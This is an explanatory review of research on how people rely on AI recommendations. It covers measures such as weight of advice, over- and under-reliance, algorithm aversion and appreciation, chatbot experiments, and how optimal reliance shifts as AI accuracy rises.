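# Human discussion and AI advice: how people combine them, and how reliance changes as the AI becomes more accurate

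## What does it mean to rely on an AI recommendation, and to rely on it well?

Many people now receive a recommendation from an AI system before they make a decision that is theirs to make. Doctors see a proposed diagnosis, loan officers a credit rating, and child protection workers a risk score for a family. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study what people do with such advice. In a typical case from breast screening, a radiologist looks at a mammogram and thinks it is normal, but the AI system then marks it as suspicious. The radiologist looks again, perhaps asks a colleague, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

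Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. If the radiologist recalls the woman because of the mark, they have relied on the system. If they stick to their first opinion, they have not relied on it in this case, however highly they think of the software.

### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is the attitude that the AI can be depended on, and researchers measure it by asking people. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose vocabulary is still used in work on AI advice, Lee and See describe how beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a customer who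 does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

What people say about trusting and relying on an AI can differ from what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for how far they trusted and would rely on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Measuring reliance therefore requires looking at people's decisions.

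Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is. Lee and See used "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They cited paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the controllers' benefit.

Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. This standard is demanding because the person has to know, in each case, whether the AI is wrong. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) also describe an easier standard, which is to rely on the system where it is more accurate than people are, and ideally only where it is right.

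Discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, separates the easier standard from the ideal one. A person can avoid under-reliance by accepting every recommendation, or over-reliance by accepting none, without discriminating. Discrimination is possible only if the AI's mistakes follow a pattern that a person could detect. For example, if software regularly mistook old scars for tumours, a radiologist could learn to discount it in those cases. If the mistakes follow no such pattern, Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it is more accurate on average than the person and never follow it when it is less accurate.

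Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. Automation bias is making an error because an automated aid gave a wrong cue or failed to give one. Lee and See recount how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The crew were complacent if nobody checked the position against another source, and they showed automation bias by holding a course that the faulty system made look right. Either can occur alone. A radiologist who barely glances at images that the software leaves unmarked is complacent even when the software is right. A person can also look carefully and still show automation bias, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available.

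Some people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm and not a person, which is called algorithm aversion. Others give it more weight for the same reason, which is called algorithm appreciation. An experimenter can detect either by showing everyone the same advice and telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. A radiologist who rejects the AI's mark is averse to algorithms only if she would have given the same mark more weight had it come from a human colleague.

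In deliberation, people discuss the reasons for and against a decision before they make it. Screening programmes often formalise it as arbitration, also called consensus discussion, in which people settle cases that earlier readers, human or AI, disagreed on or flagged. A tie-breaker, by contrast, decides alone. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to others and bear the consequences. A radiologist who expects to explain a missed cancer to a review panel is accountable in this sense, even if the panel never meets.

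### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant gives a first judgment, sees the advice, and gives a final judgment. Psychologists developed this design, called the judge–advisor system, to study how people use advice from other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI, 20 of which used some version of this design.

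The first judgment matters because a final answer close to the AI's can come about in different ways. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, the person may have started far away and moved a long way, or may have started close and hardly moved. For numerical estimates, the standard measure that separates these cases is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

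Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, an AI system predicts 20, and the doctor settles on 14. The doctor has moved 4 of the 10 days towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the doctor keeps the original estimate and 1 if the doctor fully adopts the advice. It is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice and above 1 if the doctor overshoots it.

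The ratio can be misleading when the first judgment is close to the advice. If the AI had predicted 10.5 days and the doctor had moved from 10 to 12, the weight would be 4, which is hard to interpret as a degree of reliance. If the first judgment equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore often cap extreme values. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) also separates whether people changed their answer from how far they moved, since an average weight of 0.4 could come from everyone moving 40% of the way to the advice or from 40% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it.

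People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, gives 50% as a generally rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality cancels part of the error in each. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people weight each source by how precise they think it is, a weight of w implies that they treat the adviser as w/(1 − w) times as precise as themselves. On that assumption, the average weight of 0.37 means that people treat a neutrally described adviser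 as about 0.59 times as precise as themselves. When the adviser is much more accurate than the person, the weight should be more than 50%.

A yes/no decision can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. If a radiologist thinks an image is normal and the AI system leaves it unmarked, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the decision to file it as normal, because the radiologist might have done the same without it. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision and the advice agree. Eight of the 22 experiments that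 Raees and Papangelis reviewed nonetheless reported an agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, which counts coincidental matches along with reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues consider only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, and sort them by who was right. When the AI was right and the person wrong, switching to the AI's answer is correct reliance and keeping the initial answer is under-reliance. When the person was right and the AI wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the initial answer is correct self-reliance. They then compute relative AI reliance, the share of cases in the first group where the person switches, and relative self-reliance, the share of cases in the second group where the person does not.

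The three-step design has limitations. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces people see the AI's output together with the case and never commit to an opinion of their own, and that writing down a first answer may itself anchor the second. Conversation makes reliance even harder to measure. If the radiologist sees the AI's mark, talks to a colleague and then changes the decision, the first and last judgments don't show whether the advice or the conversation led to the change. A researcher also needs a judgment recorded after the advice and before the conversation.

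### One hundred cases

Suppose a person working alone gets 70 of 100 yes/no cases right and an AI system gets 80 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong. Both are then right in 56 cases (0.7 × 0.8), only the person in 14, only the AI in 24, and neither in 6. With only two possible answers, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 62 cases before the person sees any advice. Advice can change the outcome only in the other 38. A person who ignored the AI would still match it 62% of the time.

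If the person switches in 75% of the disagreements where the AI is right and in 50% of those where it is wrong, they make 18 good switches out of 24 and 7 bad ones out of 14. They end up right in 81 cases, made up of 56 where both were right, 18 gained by switching and 7 kept by not switching.

| What the person does | Switches when only the AI is right (24 cases) | Switches when only the person is right (14 cases) | Correct out of 100 |
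|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always follows | 24 | 14 | 80 |
| Switches in 75% and 50% | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| Makes the same number of switches, at random | 15.8 | 9.2 | 76.6 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 24 | 0 | 94 |

The person who gets 81 switches 25 times. Someone who switched 25 times at random would get about 77. Depending on which answers they switched, they could get anywhere from 67, with 14 bad switches and 11 good ones, to 93. The number of switches therefore doesn't determine the score. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point about decisions in which people don't first make their own judgment. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, the person's accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%.

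A person who scores 81 has beaten both the AI and their own unaided score, which is how Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance for a whole set of decisions. The person beats the AI by only one decision, because overruling it corrects 7 wrong recommendations but rejects 6 correct ones.

The same figures show why the word "over-reliance" causes confusion. Case by case, the person over-relies 7 times and under-relies 6 times. Guo and colleagues instead use the terms for an overall rate of following that is above or below the best rate. The best number of switches here is 24 and the person makes 25, so by their definition the person over-relies by a single case. Their method splits the shortfall from the best attainable score into the loss from following at the wrong rate and the loss from following on the wrong occasions. If the cases hold enough information to reach a score of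 94, then 1 of the 13 points the person loses comes from following slightly too often and 12 come from following on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of their loss, most of which came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

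### The general formula

Let p be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's. Let h be the share of right recommendations that the person accepts when the two disagree, and f the share of wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give accuracy with advice as

accuracy = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)·a·h

The three terms are the probabilities that both are right, that the person is right and keeps their answer when the AI is wrong, and that the person is wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer. The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. With p = 0.7, a = 0.8, h = 0.75 and f = 0.5, the probability that the final answer is right is 0.56 + 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.81.

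If a person cannot tell the AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, h and f have the same value, s, and the formula simplifies to p + s(a − p). In the example, that is 70 + 10s. Following the AI more often helps because the AI is more accurate than the person, but the person can never do better than 80. Perfectly calibrated trust has the same ceiling if it is trust in the system as a whole. Knowing that the AI is right four times in five is a good reason to follow it, but it doesn't help the person identify which recommendations are wrong.

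Following recommendations more often can even make up for worse discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. For example, a cautious person who accepts 30% of right recommendations (h) and 10% of wrong ones (f) discriminates much better than a compliant person who accepts 90% and 85%, but scores 75.8 against the compliant person's 79.7. Berger and colleagues measure discrimination and readiness to follow separately, using signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. Discrimination is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into units of the normal curve. It is about 0.76 for the cautious person and 0.25 for the compliant one. Readiness to follow is the response bias c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], which is negative for people who lean towards accepting.

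When an experiment reports a single accuracy figure, it is easy to mistake another change in reliance for better discrimination between right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented the advice. People did not get better at spotting wrong advice. They overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as better discrimination.

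A single rate can also mislead. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, choosing the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, participants kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers read as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so the 72% reflects reluctance to switch far more than skill at choosing when to switch. Their average accuracy did not improve, at 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after. Explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict widened the gap between the two switching rates to about 8 points, almost entirely because participants accepted more right advice.

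Assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently is generous. If the AI failed only on cases where the person also failed, then in the 100-case example both would be right in 70 cases, only the AI in 10, only the person in none, and neither in 20. Perfect discrimination would then yield 80 correct answers, the same as always following the AI, so the person would add nothing. A human reviewer's contribution depends on being right where the AI is wrong, and average accuracy alone does not show how often that happens.

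Measured values of h and f are less favorable than 75% and 50%. Across ten datasets, with tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In the example, those rates give 75 correct decisions out of 100, which is 5 more than the person would get alone and 5 fewer than they would get by always following the AI.

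## Do people reject advice from AI or follow it too readily?

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people accepted only about a third of the correct AI advice that contradicted them, which suggests that they rely on AI too little. Recent experiments with chatbots suggest the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing algorithm aversion with under-reliance and algorithm appreciation with over-reliance. Someone can give an algorithm more weight than a colleague and still give it less than its accuracy justifies.

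### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the first effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. They started from the old puzzle that people often keep choosing human forecasters even though statistical models often forecast better. Three of their five experiments asked participants to forecast from application files how well students had done on an MBA programme. In the other two, participants estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

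Each experiment had two stages. In the first, one group watched a statistical model make forecasts, another made their own, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The first three groups learned how far off each forecast was. In the second stage, everyone chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a human's, which in most experiments meant their own.

Participants who had watched the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues traced the effect to people losing confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. Because participants were randomly assigned to see the model perform or not, the experiments show that seeing it perform caused these differences.

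For the final choice, participants had to use the model for every forecast or for none, which made it easy to turn down a model that was off by a few places each time. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, tested a less strict choice, using a model that forecast students' test scores. About a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them slightly. Much of the aversion was therefore reluctance to give up all control over the answer.

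### Giving more weight to an algorithm than to people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite pattern in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They used the three-step design and kept the advice the same while changing its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. Some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human label. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved 9 pounds towards the estimate with the algorithm label and 6 pounds with the human label.

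The pattern held for forecasts of how popular songs would become and of how attracted one person would be to another. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result expected aversion to algorithmic advice.

Appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between the algorithm's and another person's. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

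Participants in the photograph experiment gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45, below the 0.5 that is generally rational for independent advice, so they probably under-relied on the algorithm even though they appreciated it.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people's willingness to rely on algorithms depends on the task. Across four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000, they found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data. In the field studies, they advertised dating or financial advice online, from either a person or an algorithm, and counted how many people clicked.

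They also found that describing a task as one that depends on measurable facts made people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Describing algorithms as having more human-like emotional abilities had the same effect, because participants had assumed that algorithms lacked the abilities that subjective tasks require. Both manipulations changed only the descriptions, so they are good evidence that people's beliefs about whether an algorithm suits a task affect how much they rely on it.

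Task type cannot account for the first two sets of results, however. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to algorithms when people forecast airline traffic, while Logg and colleagues found appreciation when people guessed a man's weight, though the two tasks are about equally objective. People also gave the algorithm more weight when predicting romantic attraction, which is a highly subjective task.

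### Chatbots that are right and chatbots that are wrong

The advice in these experiments was mostly a single number from an unnamed model. Chatbots, by contrast, answer almost any question in fluent prose, and people decide for themselves when to ask. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people do with such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The questions came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

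In Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants worked alone and others could consult an AI assistant. On a random share of questions, hidden instructions made the assistant give a wrong answer. Participants with access consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting it also raised their confidence, including on questions they then got wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

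Futurism reported that in an experiment with 359 people, participants who asked the assistant followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They overrode wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones (20.2% against 7.3%), which shows some ability to tell them apart, but they followed the assistant so readily that this ability rarely mattered.

These rates don't necessarily conflict with the 34% that Berger and colleagues found, because the studies counted different things. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where a person had already given a different answer. Shaw and Nave had no first answers on record and counted every question on which someone chose to consult the assistant. People probably consult an assistant most when they are unsure, and some would have given the same answer without it.

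The fall in accuracy gives a rough idea of how many of the wrong answers people adopted replaced right ones. If participants consulted the assistant on half of the questions where it was wrong and followed it on 80% of those, they adopted its wrong answer on 40% of such questions, while accuracy fell by 15 points. If the assistant affected accuracy only through the answers people adopted, about 15 of every 40 adopted wrong answers replaced a right one. In the other 25 cases, participants would have been wrong anyway, with the same answer or a different one.

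Given these two changes in accuracy, if the assistant is right on a share q of questions, the average effect of access is 25q − 15(1 − q) points, so access helps when q is above 37.5%. This assumes that people would follow the assistant just as readily whatever its overall accuracy.

Wrong advice does more harm when people would have decided well on their own. Researchers at the University of Bayreuth (2026) asked people to choose between two providers of a savings plan, one of which was always cheaper overall. About 64% chose well unaided, compared with about 87% after correct AI advice and about 34% after wrong AI advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered the share who chose well by 30 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 23. On the same assumption, the AI would have to be right about 57% of the time to be worth consulting.

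### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a question when they don't know the answer. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes that choice. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so the language model answered almost every question wrongly.

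In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions that did not pay for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

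The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, participants' average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so on average their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%.

Three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The table gives percentages of all questions, first without payment and then with it.

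| Experiment | AI advice | Declined to answer, unpaid → paid | Answered correctly, unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | None | 17 → 21 | 28 → 33 |
| 2 | On request | 1 → 2 | 10 → 17 |
| 3 (843 people) | None | 32 → 41 | 28 → 27 |
| 3 | On request | 2 → 8 | 11 → 16 |
| 4 (853 people) | None | 35 → 39 | 27 → 27 |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 1 → 7 | 7 → 14 |

Payment made people ask for advice less often, on 4.93 rather than 5.44 of the six questions in the second experiment and 4.53 rather than 5.27 in the third. It also made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, though it did little to restore "I don't know" answers. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase these answers less with AI than without it, but the increases were similarly small in both cases.

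Most participants with AI would have earned more by declining every question, since they would then have lost nothing. In the third experiment, those who could ask the AI and were paid for accuracy declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and got 76% wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents.

Under this payment rule, answering pays only if one is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, people with AI and payment reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was sensible given what they believed. But the AI's advice had led them to believe, falsely, that they knew the answer.

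Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know it was unreliable. They did not know which model they were consulting, and the paper describes no feedback on whether answers were right. When the researchers tried several leading models on the same questions, the models often got all but the hardest one right, so someone used to those systems had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments therefore show that people apply a general expectation of accuracy to questions where it does not hold. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiments leave open whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

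Capraro told IBM that people normally combine a human adviser's view with their own, whereas the behaviour in these experiments looked more like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The contrast is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because no participant received the same wrong answers from a person. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle was might adopt a confident stranger's answer just as readily. Shaw and Nave likewise compared people who had the assistant with people who didn't. Both sets of experiments are evidence of over-reliance, but neither shows whether people rely on a chatbot more than they would on a person.

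### ChatGPT compared with peers and experts

*Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised 2026) directly compared reliance on advice from ChatGPT and from peers. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles written by people, an older AI model or both, and estimated what percentage of each article a person had written. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. This advice came from ChatGPT for 45 students and from another student in the session for 42.

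The students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.592 and fellow students' advice 0.326, although the two were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, ChatGPT's advice averaged 0.721, fellow students' advice 0.719, and the students' own first estimates about 0.71. If people weight each source by how precise they think it is, these weights imply that the students treated ChatGPT as about 1.5 times as precise as themselves and a fellow student as about half as precise.

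Students gave too little weight to advice from other students, even though a fellow student is on average as good as they are. They weighted ChatGPT's advice closer to the 50% benchmark, and those who received it gained more accuracy, though the gains were small in both groups (about 0.03 with ChatGPT and 0.01 with peers). Algorithm appreciation here made students less prone to the under-reliance they showed towards each other.

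In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students, some of whom received estimates from academic linguists. Participants moved furthest towards the linguists' estimates, giving them an average weight of 0.551, compared with 0.505 for ChatGPT's and 0.322 for those of earlier students. The linguists' estimates were less accurate than ChatGPT's (0.692 against 0.722), although nobody had paid the linguists for accuracy. Participants could not see how accurate the estimates were and were going by the adviser's standing.

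Not every experiment finds that people rely more on AI advice, even when the alternative is advice from peers. Fu and Hanaki cite 2025 work by Zheng and colleagues that found no general tendency to do so in numerical estimation.

### Preferring a person and following the AI anyway

Studies that compare what people want from an adviser with what they do now mainly use financial advice, because participants can invest real money. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, published a series of such experiments in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. According to the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, more than 1,250 people first stated whether they would prefer a human or an AI adviser. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a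 randomly assigned adviser, and could revise their decision. Most preferred a human, but human and AI advice changed their decisions by about the same amount.

An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, one with 138 people and 32 rounds of investment and the other with 578 people and 26 rounds. The average weight of advice in the first was 0.43, with no difference between the human and the AI adviser. On a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for AI, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, the average was 56.78, a slight preference for a human. People with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, whether human or AI. People's intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between the two did.

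Most people can choose a human adviser over an AI even when the two influence them almost equally. Suppose everyone would give a human's advice a weight of 0.44 and an AI's 0.42. Asked to choose one adviser, they might all pick the human, and a survey would report unanimous aversion to AI. If the researcher instead assigned the advisers, people would move towards the advice by nearly the same distance in either case. Comparing the weights of advice shows how large the difference is, which a forced choice does not record.

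*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found, in three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments, that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this preference to uncertainty about what AI can do, which goes away once people see its recommendations.

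People also misjudge how much an AI sways them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* describes an experiment with 767 people in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral question moved opinions about as much as the same advice from a supposed human adviser. ChatGPT's stance was random, and 80% of participants thought they would not have been influenced.

### Why both results can hold

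Part of the conflict arises because stating a preference differs from acting on advice, and the investment experiments tested this by measuring both in the same people. The earlier studies also differed in this way, since Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit to one forecaster, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. But some behaviour does favour human advisers. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave customers investment advice produced either by AI alone or by AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow the advice in their actual investments.

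Other studies had similar results to the bank's. Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both, and found that people preferred the human forecasts, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* distinguishes evaluating advice from deciding whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that aversion to AI advice exists only in what people say. Bank customers may also value having a person to talk to or hold responsible, which an anonymous adviser in an experiment cannot offer.

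The explanation with the clearest experimental support is whether people have seen the adviser make mistakes, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the model's errors or not. Participants in the photograph experiment got one estimate and no correction, so they saw nothing that could have shaken their confidence. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* similarly found that watching how investments turned out along the way weakened people's preference for ChatGPT's advice. The paper attributes this to outcomes distracting people from the quality of the recommendation, since good investments can lose money for a while.

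People sometimes keep relying on a chatbot after seeing it make errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants learned after each question whether they were right and earned money for correct answers, yet wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Because they received feedback and payment together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also covered only a short run of questions, and according to *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, most evidence on aversion and appreciation comes from single decisions.

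Castelo and colleagues tested the effect of task type by changing how they described the task, and later work partly supports their findings. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* reports that result from experiments by Paolo Riva and colleagues. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports that people prefer human experts more strongly in health care than in finance, although participants were equally likely to follow an AI recommendation in both.

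Other tests have produced evidence against the explanation. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. The moral advice that influenced people equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a person also concerned a subjective matter. Castelo and colleagues ran their experiments before chatbots were widely used, and part of the effect they found depended on the belief that algorithms cannot handle subjective questions. People who have used a chatbot for personal advice may no longer believe this, but these experiments did not test whether that is why the effect has weakened.

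The alternative to the AI's advice also matters, and both Logg and colleagues and Fu and Hanaki varied it directly. People can seem to overvalue an AI when the alternative is a fellow student and undervalue the same AI when the alternative is a linguist. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was usually the participant's own judgment, which people tend to favour over anyone else's. Participants who chose their own judgment over the model may have been showing self-confidence as much as aversion to algorithms. But in one experiment the alternative was another person's forecasts, and seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it.

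## Does reliance rise and fall with the accuracy of the AI?

The person in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 cases right alone and 81 with the help of an AI that is right in 80. Suppose a new version of the AI is right in 95 cases, while the person's ability and habits stay the same and their errors are still independent of the AI's. On average, both are now right in 66.5 cases, only the AI in 28.5, and only the person in 3.5. If the person still accepts 75% of the AI's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones when the two disagree, the person gets about 90 cases right (66.5 + 21.4 + 1.8). That is about nine more than before but five fewer than the AI gets alone, because the person rejects about 7 right recommendations and fewer than 2 wrong ones.

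With these habits the person gets 35 + 57.5a cases right out of 100, where a is the AI's accuracy as a fraction. They are more accurate than the AI only when its accuracy is below about 82%. Even with a perfect AI they would get only 92.5 right, because they would still reject a quarter of its corrections.

### How much more should people follow a better AI?

When the 80% AI contradicts the person, the odds that the AI is right are 24 to 14, or about 1.7 to 1. For the 95% AI they are 28.5 to 3.5, or about 8 to 1. A doubt that justifies overruling the first AI may be too weak to justify overruling the second. In signal detection theory, the best response bias is c = −ln(odds)/d′, where d′ measures how well the person can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People should lean further towards accepting the AI's answer when the odds are higher or d′ is lower. In the example d′ is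 0.67, which gives the following results.

| AI's accuracy alone | Person with unchanged habits | Best possible with the same discrimination | Share of wrong recommendations accepted at that best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 37% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 81.4% | 68% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 90.1% | 95% |
| 95% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

People who keep the same habits do well with an AI that is right 70% or 80% of the time, but lose five points with one that is right 95% of the time. The last column also shows that a rising rate of over-reliance isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Someone who makes the best use of the 95% AI accepts nearly all of its wrong recommendations, because rejecting them would mean rejecting many more right ones.

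The rule treats both kinds of error as equally serious. A radiologist who thinks missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall should be slower to accept the AI's judgment when it labels a scan normal than when it labels one suspicious.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

People can learn how accurate an AI is by being told or by watching it work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied these separately. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Some people read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in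 reliance came from the statement alone.

People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who were told it was 60% or 70% accurate or were given no figure. Within each of these two groups, the stated accuracy made little difference, so reliance rose in a step rather than in proportion to accuracy. Paying people $0.10 for each correct prediction made no detectable difference to reliance.

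Halfway through the 40 predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards.

Telling people how accurate an AI is can increase their reliance on it, even when it does no better than chance on a yes/no question. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 study of deception detection, people followed the machine more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed almost all of this effect. People may therefore take any accuracy figure as a recommendation unless someone explains what it means.

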